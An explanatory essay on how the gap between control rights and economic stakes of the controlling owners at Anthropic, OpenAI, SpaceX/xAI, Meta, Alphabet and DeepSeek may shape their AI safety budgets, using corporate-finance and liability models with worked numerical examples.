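# How Controlling Owners' Financial Incentives Affect Safety Spending at AI Developers

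## Who controls the leading AI developers, and whose money is at stake

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT models and Anthropic's Claude. They largely decide for themselves how much money, computing power and staff time to spend on safety, and at most of them a handful of people can make that decision. Elon Musk has more than four-fifths of the votes at SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the developer xAI. Seven co-founders of Anthropic jointly hold a single share that outvotes all the others on most questions. A nonprofit foundation appoints every director of OpenAI's business.

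These people and bodies have very different amounts at stake. Musk's holding was worth roughly $700 billion at the valuation SpaceX expected when it went public in June 2026, while the trustees who choose most of Anthropic's board have no financial interest in the company. Economists have studied for decades how a mismatch between control and financial stake changes the way a company uses its resources. Safety spending is a likely place to find such an effect, because safety work costs money now and much of its benefit goes to people who own no shares.

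### Votes, profits and the gap between them

A share in a company usually carries both cash-flow rights and control rights. Cash-flow rights are the owner's portion of the profits and of the price if someone buys the company. Control rights are the owner's portion of the votes, or a power to appoint and remove directors. If every share has one vote, someone who owns 10% of the stock has a right to 10% of the profits and 10% of the votes. A controlling owner is a person, group or body that can decide who runs the company, even if it owns little of the company.

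Founders who want to raise money without giving up control usually issue two classes of stock, with ten votes per share for themselves and one vote per share for the public. If an owner holds a fraction x of all the shares, all with ten votes, and everyone else holds one-vote shares, the owner has 10x / (1 + 9x) of the votes. An owner with one-eleventh of the equity, about 9%, has half the votes, and an owner with 40% has 87%.

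The wedge is the gap between control rights and cash-flow rights. An owner with 60% of the votes and 15% of the profits has a wedge of 45 percentage points. If that owner approves a safety team that costs $100 million a year, the owner bears $15 million of the cost and the other shareholders bear the rest. If the owner cancels the team, the savings are split the same way. The wedge alone is therefore not enough to predict whether safety spending will rise or fall. That depends on what else the owner gains from having control.

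Economists call that something else the private benefits of control, meaning whatever a controlling owner gains that other shareholders do not. These benefits can include money, such as a contract with another company the owner has, as well as prestige or the power to steer a technology. Musk gave a fairly pure example at Tesla, his car company, which has only one class of stock. According to Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company*, he argued in 2025 that he needed more votes at Tesla before he would feel comfortable building up its AI work, because he feared that activist investors might take the company over. "Private" does not imply selfish here, so a wish to make AI safe for humanity also counts if the owner cares about it more than the other shareholders do.

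Safety spending means the money, computing power and staff time that a developer devotes to making its AI systems safe, including research, testing, monitoring and security. It is not always clear what counts, because some of this spending also serves the company's commercial interests. For example, guarding a model against theft protects the public from whoever might steal it and also protects the company's most valuable trade secret.

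### Three ways for safety to lose resources

In tunnelling, a controlling owner moves a company's resources to themselves or to their other companies, often through deals that are formally legal. For example, the owner with 15% of a developer might also own all of a data-centre business that rents servers to the developer at 30% above the market price. For each dollar the developer overpays, the owner loses 15 cents as a shareholder in the developer but gains a dollar through the data-centre business. The other shareholders lose the remaining 85 cents, and the developer has one dollar less to spend on other things, such as safety tests.

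In a reallocation, a chief executive might take several thousand chips from the team that tests models for dangerous abilities and give them to a team that is trying to finish a product. No money leaves the company, and if the product sells, every shareholder gains in proportion to their shares, so shareholders may well approve. Any loss falls on people outside the company, or on everyone later if the untested model does damage.

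A developer can breach its stated mission only if it has made an earlier promise. Suppose it tells the public that a tenth of its computing power will go to safety research, citing its charter as the reason, and then supplies a fiftieth. The chips may have gone to the same product team as in plain reallocation, but now somebody can hold the company to its word. Diversion covers both tunnelling and reallocation that breaks a commitment on safety resources, but not reallocation where no commitment existed, however unwise.

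A company can also drop the promise. xAI did something close to this, according to the safety index published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers. xAI registered in Nevada as an ordinary company in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation the following month, with the stated purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". It ended that status in May 2024 without announcing it, and its lawyers kept describing it in court as a benefit corporation for another year. After May 2024, spending less on safety would not have broken any duty under the benefit corporation charter, whether or not it would have done so before.

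### Anthropic

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal reported an offer price of $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.1 trillion based on the shares then outstanding, or about $1.5 trillion including shares that options and similar claims could create. The public offering raised $81.3 billion, and a group of chip and technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately.

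Anthropic has five classes of common stock, according to *Anthropic IPO*, a Financial Express article that draws on the amended prospectus. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each and a claim on profits. Class N shares belong mainly to business partners and have no general vote, but they usually convert to Class A shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them. Class F shares for the founders, Class T shares for a trust, and Class E shares for employees carry votes or appointment rights but no claim on profits.

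Founder LLC, a company set up for the purpose, holds the only Class F share. Its members are chief executive Dario Amodei, president and board chair Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders as a whole. Libnanews, citing the final prospectus in *Anthropic*, explained that this percentage is fixed, so it doesn't change however many Class A shares Anthropic issues.

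Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, and a simple majority normally decides how to cast the Class F vote. Protos pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that four people can therefore direct it. Some decisions need a larger majority. If the founders cannot agree, the Class F vote generally follows the split among Class A holders, provided enough members take part. Dario Amodei does not control the company alone, whereas one person controls SpaceX. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member of Founder LLC.

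The founders also own a good deal of ordinary stock. A companion article from Financial Express, also titled *Anthropic IPO*, listed their holdings before and after the offering. Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares, worth about $280 million at the offer price, and kept between 238 and 242 million, worth about $20 billion. Each founder's remaining stake is 3.2% of Class A but a smaller share of Anthropic, because the company's equity also includes Class N shares. Together, the seven hold about 1.68 billion shares, worth $139 billion, which is close to 13% of the company on the lower valuation and a little over 9% on the higher one. The counts include some options and stock units, so they slightly overstate what the founders own outright.

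Founder LLC holds 50.1% of the votes, so the wedge is roughly 37 to 41 percentage points. Each of the seven founders has another 1.6% of the votes through their own Class A shares. The founders don't have to vote those shares the way Founder LLC votes, but if they all did, they would together have about 61% of the votes.

The wedge between the founders' votes and their economic stake can widen over time. A founder with ten-vote shares gives up votes by selling them, but Anthropic's founders do not lose votes when they sell, because the weight of the Class F share does not depend on their stake. UA.News, in *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, relayed a CNBC report in which the company made this point itself and warned that investors' interests may differ from those of the founders. Dario Amodei wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all of Anthropic's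 co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they did so entirely in Anthropic stock, their joint stake would drop to around 2% or 2.5% of the company, and Class F would still carry 50.1% of the votes.

It is debatable whether a pledged share still counts as the founder's own money. Someone who plans to give $16 billion to a cause they care about has a reason to want a high share price, perhaps nearly as strong as if they planned to keep the money. Founders can also keep voting control of shares they give away. Dario Amodei, for example, holds irrevocable proxies over 4.6 million shares that already belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold money for charity.

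In a close reading of the prospectus in the newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz found that the number of Class E votes an Anthropic employee gets is almost entirely proportional to the shares the employee has pledged to charity. Anthropic also plans to commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* in International Business Times Australia. The fund will hold Class N stock, which does not carry a vote.

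Some of the largest financial interests in Anthropic come with hardly any control. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but their Class N shares give them no say in ordinary votes. Both companies also sell Anthropic computing power, so they earn money from it whether or not its stock does well.

### The trust and the limits on it

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, holds the company's single Class T share, which elects four of its seven directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose, and the trust is meant to ensure that a majority of the directors take that purpose seriously. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written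 by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel, explained that it grew out of the founders' belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* said the trust would choose a growing portion of the board, eventually a majority.

NDTV Profit noted in *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves. They can choose directors who would, since the board hires and fires the chief executive. Founder LLC dominates the election of the other three directors and nearly every other stockholder vote.

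The most important open question about Anthropic's structure is how firmly the trust holds its four seats. Under the original terms, a supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement, and the required supermajority grew over time. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details and that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the legal scholars Fried and Reiter approved of the same provision, describing it as a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority of stockholders end the trust and remove the directors it appointed.

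Mowshowitz concluded from the listing prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The Class E shares are probably part of that mechanism, since they vote only on a narrow set of matters. Libnanews noted that the Class T share has its own conditions of amendment but did not list them, and those conditions determine how strong the trust is. If a bare majority of employee votes can amend the share's terms, the trust keeps its four seats only as long as the founders are content. A very high threshold would make the trust close to independent. Either way, insiders now have at least some of the power that Fried and Reiter attributed to investors. Those insiders own a great deal of stock, and under the Class E rule the employees with the most votes are those who have promised to give most of it away.

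Critics have also asked whether the trustees would use their power for safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* said it was unclear what would happen if the trustees lost faith in the founders and tried to correct the company's course. The board does have a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard in *Who controls powerful AI?*

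The founders can lose their voting power. If fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F and Class E shares without payment. The whole process takes 540 days, or about a year and a half. The Los Angeles Times reported about three years, which does not match the terms other outlets cited from the filing. Dissolving Founder LLC could also end the arrangement. Afterwards, the trust would keep its seats and the Class A holders would elect the other directors. The board would split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

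### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The subsidiary capped what investors could earn, with any surplus going to the nonprofit. In December 2024 OpenAI's leaders proposed to free the business from the nonprofit's control and give the nonprofit shares in exchange. In an open letter called *Not For Private Gain*, critics argued that the plan was illegal and asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. In May 2025 the nonprofit's chairman announced that the nonprofit would keep control.

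In October 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalisation that made its business a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. According to Fried and Reiter, the Foundation appoints every director of the business and can veto major transactions, and its Safety and Security Committee can block any company action related to safety and security. They add that the business's directors must disregard investors' interests entirely on those matters. All but one of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, so the overseers are mostly the same people as the directors they oversee.

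The Future of Life Institute reports that the Foundation's equity was worth about $130 billion at the time. OpenAI announced that this was around 26% of the company and that Microsoft held roughly 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest. New shares issued since then will have reduced both percentages. Although Microsoft had slightly more equity than the Foundation, it had no power to appoint directors. The Foundation controlled the whole board, so the wedge between its control and its share of the equity was about 74 points.

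The Foundation is a charity, so its directors do not keep the profits from its $130 billion stake in OpenAI. Those profits are meant for projects such as a $25 billion programme on curing diseases and on resilience to AI. But the Foundation's budget depends on OpenAI's share price, and it receives additional shares if the business reaches a valuation milestone. The committee that can halt an unsafe product therefore belongs to an institution that gets richer when the product succeeds. Anthropic's trust has no financial interest in whether a product succeeds or fails. One could argue that the Foundation's stake makes it a more responsible overseer, since it bears part of the cost of its own vetoes, or equally that the stake discourages it from using them.

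The formal powers also have a practical limit. In November 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently in part over safety. About 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The directors reinstated Altman, and most of them soon left the board. Employees had no vote, but they had leverage because they could work elsewhere and the business was worth little without them.

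Fried and Reiter take the episode as evidence that unaccountable guardians may do too much as well as too little. Their other example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Its independent directors fought the parent company, Unilever, over sales in Israel and ended up ensuring that the sales would continue indefinitely. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may likewise have become less safe, because several of its most safety-minded researchers eventually left and started rival companies. Their argument rests on two cases, one of them outside AI, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have spent its money if the dismissal had held. It seems sound to draw the narrower lesson that a right to appoint directors gives less control than it appears to when the staff can quit.

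The October 2025 settlement may not be permanent either. One observer quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI go back to the attorneys general to have it modified if the structure prevented the company from getting a good price in a public offering.

Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI. The Foundation's directors' current holdings in OpenAI and in companies that do business with it are not public.

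### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX acquired xAI, the maker of the Grok models, on 2 February 2026, less than a year after xAI had acquired the social network X. Musk already controlled all three companies. SpaceX went public in June. Public investors hold Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June, put Musk's expected share of the vote after the offering at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks took up their option on extra shares. The Tech Portal's account of the final proceeds indicates that they did. News reports usually give a figure of about 85%, which was his share before the listing. He then held 93.6% of Class B shares and 85.1% of all votes, according to *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO* in International Business Times UK. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board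 as a separate group, so Musk would still control that majority even if his share of the total vote fell below half.

His economic stake is large by the standards of controlling owners. Fortune (2026) reported that he holds roughly 5 billion shares, worth about $700 billion at the expected valuation of $1.75 trillion. That is about 40% of the company, or 38% using the $135 offer price and the $1.77 trillion valuation at listing. His wedge is therefore between 42 and 44 points, close to that of Anthropic's founders, but a 1% fall in the share price costs him about $7 billion, compared with about $200 million for each Anthropic founder.

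Elon Musk's financial incentive at SpaceX comes from stock rather than salary. SpaceX paid him $54,080 in 2025, against $85.8 million for its president, Gwynne Shotwell, according to *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. The board granted him one billion restricted Class B shares, which vest, or become fully his, only when the company meets certain goals. Fortune (2026), in an earlier report on the prospectus, described 15 nearly equal portions of about 67 million shares, each with its own target for SpaceX's market value. The full award requires a market value of $7.5 trillion. The shares vest only if a permanent colony of at least one million people also exists on Mars. A further award depends on building giant data centres in space.

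None of those reported goals concerns the safety of AI systems. If SpaceX reaches both the top market value and the Mars colony, the billion-share award gives Musk stock potentially worth $600 billion or more, but if it falls short, he loses nothing on the unvested shares. That tends to make risk more attractive to him, though his existing $700 billion tends to make it less so. Gerut (2026) reported in *Elon Musk bullet-proofed his $1 trillion 'Mars-shot' pay at SpaceX* that he keeps almost complete control of the company whether or not he reaches Mars or puts any data centres in orbit.

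Other shareholders have few ways to object. Mint reported that SpaceX uses a provision of Texas law to block lawsuits by shareholders who together own less than 3% of the stock, or about $53 billion at the listing price. Musk also controls or has large stakes in other companies, above all Tesla, whose shareholders approved a separate pay package for him in 2025 that could be worth more than $1 trillion. Its targets include sales of humanoid robots. A dollar of AI resources may be worth more to him in one of his companies than in another. Tunnelling requires such a difference, but the difference is not evidence that tunnelling has occurred.

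### Meta, Alphabet and DeepSeek

Meta and Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, use older versions of the two-class design. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of Meta's votes in 2025 on roughly 13% of its equity, close to what the ten-vote formula predicts, and he takes a salary of one dollar. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together had around 52% of Alphabet's votes on roughly a tenth of its equity. Alphabet also has a third, non-voting class of shares, which lets it issue stock without diluting the founders' votes.

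Neither company has a body like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's Foundation, and the Future of Life Institute lists both as for-profit companies. Their founders' wealth depends mostly on advertising. A safety budget that would strain a stand-alone developer is tiny for companies of this size, so cost is a less convincing reason to cut it. Alphabet is also one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, so its founders profit indirectly from a competitor's success.

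DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, is private and discloses little. Press reports from early 2025, based on Chinese company records, put the stake of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, at about 84%. Liang also runs the hedge fund High-Flyer, which funded DeepSeek's early work. If the figure still holds, his wedge is at most 16 points, the smallest of the group, and he bears about 84% of the cost of any safety work and keeps the same share of any saving. A small wedge removes most of the conflict between him and other shareholders, but it does not protect people outside the company whom an unsafe model might harm.

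The table gives the wedge in percentage points. For the two mission bodies, it compares board seats with equity, so their figures are not strictly comparable with those based on voting shares.

| Developer and controlling owner | Votes or appointment rights | Economic stake | Wedge | Pay and other holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: seven co-founders, through Founder LLC | 50.1% of general votes; about 61% with their own shares | About 9–13% together | About 37–41 on Class F alone | About $20 billion of stock each at the offer price; 80% of wealth pledged to charity |
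| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | None | 57 | Trustees have no financial stake |
| OpenAI: OpenAI Foundation | Appoints all directors; vetoes on major deals and safety | About 26% in October 2025 | About 74 | More shares at a valuation milestone; directors' current personal holdings not public |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI: Elon Musk | About 82%; about 85% before the listing | About 38–40% | About 42–44 | $54,080 in 2025; one billion restricted shares; Tesla stock and awards |
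| Meta: Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% in 2025 | About 13% | About 48 | Salary of $1 |
| Alphabet: Larry Page and Sergey Brin | About 52% in 2025 | Roughly a tenth | About 40 | Indirect interest in Anthropic through Alphabet |
| DeepSeek: Liang Wenfeng | Majority control | About 84% in early 2025, from press reports | At most 16 | High-Flyer hedge fund; DeepSeek's accounts not public |

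## How an owner's stake changes the choice of a safety budget

A controlling owner with a small stake can gain from tunnelling because the other shareholders bear most of the loss. *Investor Protection and Corporate Valuation* (La Porta et al., 2002) expresses this in a formula that is now standard. In its model, a single owner has complete control of a company and a fraction *a* of its cash-flow rights. Before the company pays dividends, the owner can tunnel a fraction *s* of the profits, for example through a high salary, a cheap personal loan or a deal with another company they own.

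Tunnelling is costly even where it is legal, because the owner has to set up intermediary companies and take legal risks. In the simplest version of the model, tunnelling a fraction s costs the owner k·s²/2 of the profits, where k is higher if the law protects other shareholders better. As a fraction of profits, the owner ends up with

a(1 − s) + s − k·s²/2

The first term is the owner's share of the dividends, s is the amount tunnelled, and the last term is the cost of tunnelling it. An extra dollar of tunnelling brings in a dollar but lowers the owner's dividends by a, so it is worth 1 − a before costs. The cost of that extra dollar is k·s, which rises as the owner takes more. The owner stops when the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

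s = (1 − a) / k

With k = 5, chosen only for illustration, an owner with a 10% stake tunnels 18% of the profits and an owner with a 50% stake tunnels 10%. When the owner has a 10% stake, the other shareholders lose 16.2% of the profits. Half of that enriches the owner, and the other half covers the costs of tunnelling. If the law is stricter and k doubles to 10, the two owners tunnel 9% and 5%, so the size of the stake matters less.

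The formula describes money leaving the company. We can't infer from it whether the safety budget shrinks, because the owner might tunnel cash that would otherwise have gone to dividends. To draw conclusions about the safety budget, we need to know how an owner chooses between different uses of the company's money.

### Why a small stake distorts choices

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, argued that a manager who has sold some of the shares runs a company differently from a sole owner, picking activities that make the company worth less in total because other people bear part of the loss. They called the resulting losses agency costs and divided them into what the investors spend on monitoring the manager, what the manager spends on reassuring the investors, and the loss that remains after both. At an AI developer, an investor might pay for an audit of how the company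 uses its chips, and a founder might pay lawyers to write a binding charter. Even then, some of the chips would probably go to projects the founder likes more than the investors do.

Shareholders can usually vote out a manager who does this too much. Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, studied owners whom nobody can remove and who hold only a small part of the equity. Suppose such an owner has to choose between two projects, and the worse project gives the owner an extra private benefit B. The owner picks the worse project whenever the better one is ahead in total value by less than

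B × (1 − a) / a

The multiplier (1 − a)/a is 1 for an owner with half the equity and 9 for an owner with a tenth. In Bebchuk and colleagues' example, the private benefit is worth 3% of the value of the worse project. An owner with a 50% stake turns down the better project only if it is worth less than 3% more than the worse one, whereas an owner with a 10% stake turns it down if it is worth up to 27% more.

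Suppose that releasing a model first is worth $300 million to an owner in prestige, while waiting two months for more tests would raise the company's value by avoiding lawsuits and lost customers. An owner with a 50% stake waits only if the gain to the company, minus the lost prestige, is more than $300 million. For an owner with a 10% stake, that difference must exceed $2.7 billion. The private benefit could also come from the tests. An owner who badly wants the model to be safe would give up far more of the company's value for testing with a 10% stake than with a 50% stake.

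Bebchuk and colleagues also expect these owners to keep cash and expand, because a larger company gives them more to control. If an owner with a 10% stake gets a private benefit worth 5% of an asset's value, the owner will refuse to sell the asset for less than 45% above what it is worth to the company. For a developer, this suggests more data centres and more staff, but it doesn't show how much of either would go to safety. Reputation and law restrain owners to some extent. An owner who wants to sell more shares later has a reason to treat existing shareholders well, since new investors will pay less if they expect to lose out.

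### A simple model of the safety budget

The model below applies the same reasoning to safety spending. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it.

A company spends x on safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster to p·e^(−x/b). With no spending the chance is p, and each additional b of spending cuts it to about 37% of its previous level. A disaster costs the company L, so the owner loses aL as a shareholder. The owner also suffers a personal loss G, which includes a ruined reputation and distress at the harm to other people. For each dollar the company spends elsewhere instead of on safety, the owner gains m on top of their share of the saving. This gain might be prestige from a faster product launch, or profit at another company they own.

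The owner's expected cost is therefore

(a + m)x + p·e^(−x/b) × (aL + G)

An extra dollar of safety costs the owner a + m and reduces their expected loss from a disaster by (p/b)·e^(−x/b) × (aL + G). Setting these equal gives the budget that the owner chooses:

x = b·ln[p(aL + G) / (b(a + m))]

If the expression in square brackets is below 1, the owner spends nothing.

Let b be $1 billion, p be 10% and L be $100 billion. If an owner has no private motives, G and m are both 0 and the stake cancels out of the formula. The owner then chooses a safety budget of $2.30 billion whether they hold 1% of the company or all of it. An owner with a 10% stake pays a tenth of the safety bill and bears a tenth of the loss, so they weigh the two as a sole owner would.

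The owner's stake affects the safety budget only when the owner has private motives. The table shows the budget for each combination of stake and motives, with the remaining chance of disaster in brackets.

| Owner's private motives | 10% stake | 50% stake |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.30 billion (1.0%) | $2.30 billion (1.0%) |
| Personal loss from a disaster, G = $10 billion | $3.00 billion (0.5%) | $2.48 billion (0.8%) |
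| Gain of 10 cents per dollar withheld, m = 0.1 | $1.61 billion (2.0%) | $2.12 billion (1.2%) |

An owner's private motives affect safety spending more when the owner's stake is small. An owner who dreads a disaster spends $700 million more than the neutral level with a 10% stake, but only about $180 million more with a 50% stake. An owner who gains by withholding money spends about $690 million less than the neutral level with a 10% stake and about $180 million less with a 50% stake.

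Real owners probably have both kinds of motive. In the model, an owner spends more than the neutral $2.30 billion if the owner's concern G is larger than m × L, less if G is smaller, and exactly $2.30 billion if the two are equal. With m = 0.1, m × L is $10 billion. The stake a affects how far the owner moves from the neutral budget, but the direction depends entirely on what the owner wants.

These results support both sides of the debate about insulating founders from investors. Shareholders who could remove the owner and cared only about money would push the safety budget towards $2.30 billion. An insulated owner can ignore them and spend $3.00 billion, which halves the chance of disaster compared with that budget, but an insulated owner with other priorities can spend $1.61 billion, which doubles it. People who trust a particular founder may therefore be right to want that founder insulated.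 However, the voting rights usually remain after the evidence about the founder's motives is out of date, because the founder can start another company, accept a new pay package or change their mind.

Outsiders can see some of m, since an owner's other companies and pay awards often appear in public filings. G is much harder to observe, because every founder of an AI developer has a reason to claim to worry about disasters, whether or not they would give up any money to prevent one.

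The formula gives no usable budget for someone with no stake and nothing to gain by withholding money, such as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If such a person has any concern about a disaster, their preferred budget is infinite, because safety costs them nothing. Real trustees would set a limit, since a bankrupt developer cannot pay for safety research, but they would have to rely on their judgement to choose it. Fried and Reiter worry that unaccountable guardians may do too much as well as too little, which fits this case well.

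### Harm to people who own no shares

So far the model includes only the losses of the company and its owner. Suppose a disaster would also do $900 billion of harm to outsiders, for a total of $1 trillion. The budget that minimises the cost to everyone is then $4.61 billion. Even an owner with no private motives, whose interests match those of the other shareholders perfectly, would spend only half that.

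Raising the safety budget from $2.30 billion to $4.61 billion lowers the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1%. The increase leaves the company $1.4 billion worse off, even after accounting for the disasters it avoids, but spares outsiders $8.1 billion in expected harm. Shareholders who care only about this company's profits would therefore vote against it.

An owner who cared enough about outsiders could close the gap, and a small stake makes this easier. To choose $4.61 billion, an owner with a 10% stake needs a G of $90 billion, which means weighing each dollar of harm to outsiders at 10 cents. An owner with a 50% stake has to weigh it at 50 cents. The owner with the smaller stake needs less altruism because the other shareholders pay for 90% of the safety spending. This is perhaps the best economic case for giving control to people who own little of a developer, but it only holds if they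 care about outsiders.

### Limited liability and insurance

Making the company pay for all the harm it does would not fix this if the company in the model is worth $100 billion. L would stay at $100 billion instead of rising to $1 trillion, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but creditors and victims cannot normally claim their other property.

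In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed people and companies that cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of damage like one that does $30,000, because they lose everything either way. Shavell's example of a company was an electric utility with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't and then spend too little on running it safely.

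Liability still increases safety spending if a disaster alone would not wipe out the company. Suppose that a disaster would cost the $100 billion company only $40 billion in lost business if nobody could sue. Its best safety budget would be $1.39 billion. With full liability, a disaster would wipe the company out, so its best budget would rise to $2.30 billion, still half of what the public would want. A company with less than $10 billion to lose would spend nothing on safety in this model. Shavell found the same pattern under strict liability, where injurers pay for any harm they cause. Injurers with very few assets take no care, and above some threshold they take more care the more they own.

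Under a negligence rule, injurers pay only if their precautions fell short of a required standard. Shavell found that this rule works better than strict liability for injurers with limited assets, because meeting the standard frees them from liability. He assumed that care takes effort but no money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* assumed instead that care costs money, and found that strict liability then leads to more care than negligence does. Most AI safety work requires spending on salaries and chips, so lawmakers should be wary of applying Shavell's ranking to AI developers.

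A company close to bankruptcy may also find safety spending cheap, because the money would otherwise go to its victims. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, credits this point to the economist Beard and notes, following Shavell, that the effect is small for unlikely disasters. If the chance of losing everything is 1%, a dollar of safety effectively costs the company about 99 cents.

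The policy writer Dean Ball pointed out that a cyberattack using an Anthropic model might do $5 trillion of damage and that Anthropic was then worth $800 billion. He concluded that companies have "little incentive" to avoid such events. Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, replied that the incentive is large, but smaller than it should be because the company's losses are capped. Baker assumed that the disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening and that an $800 billion company is effectively bankrupt once it owes $400 billion. The expected loss is then $500 million for society and $40 million for the company. If safety spending has diminishing returns, the company spends $13.3 million, when $35.2 million would be best for society.

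Baker's figures fit this section's formula if b is about $8.7 million, so they are a second illustration of the same model rather than independent evidence. Both sets of figures depend on guesses about how well safety spending works. In both, a company becomes more careful as it becomes more valuable, but only slowly. If b is $1 billion, a tenfold rise in the amount a company can lose adds $2.30 billion to its safety budget.

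Insurance could in principle make a company face losses that it couldn't pay itself. If an insurer covers an extra $20 billion of harm to outsiders and charges a fair premium that falls as the company becomes safer, the company has a reason to act as though it had $120 billion to lose. Its safety budget then rises from $2.30 billion to $2.48 billion. But few companies would buy such a policy voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 loss spends seven-tenths of the premium covering harm they would never have had to pay for.

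Governments can make insurance compulsory, or require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they do something dangerous. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can see how careful a company is and to weaken it when they cannot. An insurer can easily check whether a factory has sprinklers, but it is harder to check how well a utility trains its reactor operators. Most AI safety work looks more like that training.

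The amount of insurance available is also small compared with the possible harm. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover by combining policies, and that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. International Business Times Australia reported that Anthropic warned of an uninsurable catastrophic AI incident in its listing prospectus.

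Trout nonetheless doubts that inability to pay is the main problem with developers' incentives. A sudden $20 billion liability would not bankrupt a company like Alphabet or Meta. In 2025, Trout thought it could bankrupt several start-ups, possibly including Anthropic, but this no longer holds for Anthropic, whose public offering raised about four times that amount. Trout also suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Trout calls this an intuition, but it is plausible because owners like these care about much more than their company's current assets.

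The $20 billion figure is based on what insurers can cover, but a disaster could do far more damage. No developer could pay Ball's $5 trillion. Trout's argument is therefore better evidence that ordinary insurance can't do much about the largest risks than that the largest developers could pay for the damage. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. Trout favours a compulsory scheme in which a specialised insurer covers catastrophes.

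### Is extra safety a gift to the public or a cost to investors?

The owner with a 10% stake spends $3.00 billion because of a personal concern worth $10 billion. Compared with the neutral budget of $2.30 billion, this makes the company about $193 million worse off on average. The owner bears $19 million of that loss and the other shareholders bear $174 million. The higher budget also reduces the owner's expected personal loss by $50 million and the expected harm to outsiders by $4.5 billion.

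To investors, this looks like any other private benefit of control, because the owner has spent $174 million of other people's money on something the owner wanted. In Bebchuk and colleagues' terms, the owner has chosen a project with a lower value for shareholders and a higher private benefit. Investors could also object that nobody checks whether the owner's concerns are sensible. A founder might spend heavily on a research programme they find fascinating and call it safety, and neither shareholders nor the public would gain.

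The public could argue that investors had no right to the $174 million if earning it meant exposing strangers to a risk without paying them for it. When Bebchuk and colleagues describe a choice as inefficient, they count only the value to the company's owners. Once we include outsiders, the larger budget is the efficient one. Lenders can demand contractual restrictions before lending to a risky borrower, but the people whom a dangerous model might harm have no such opportunity.

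Investors may also have accepted the cost when they bought their shares. Jensen and Meckling argued that companies can sell stock even though everyone knows that managers won't maximise its value. Buyers who expect a founder to spend more on safety than profit requires will offer less for the shares, so the founder pays for the policy. This argument is fairly strong for Anthropic, which warned investors that their interests may differ from the founders'. It is weaker when an owner announces a costly new mission after investors have bought in.

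Jensen and Meckling also warned against asking whether a firm has a "social responsibility", since a firm is a set of contracts between people with conflicting aims. That view seems helpful in this dispute, which is about whether the public or the investors had the better claim to the extra $700 million. Spending it on safety protects the public but costs the investors money.

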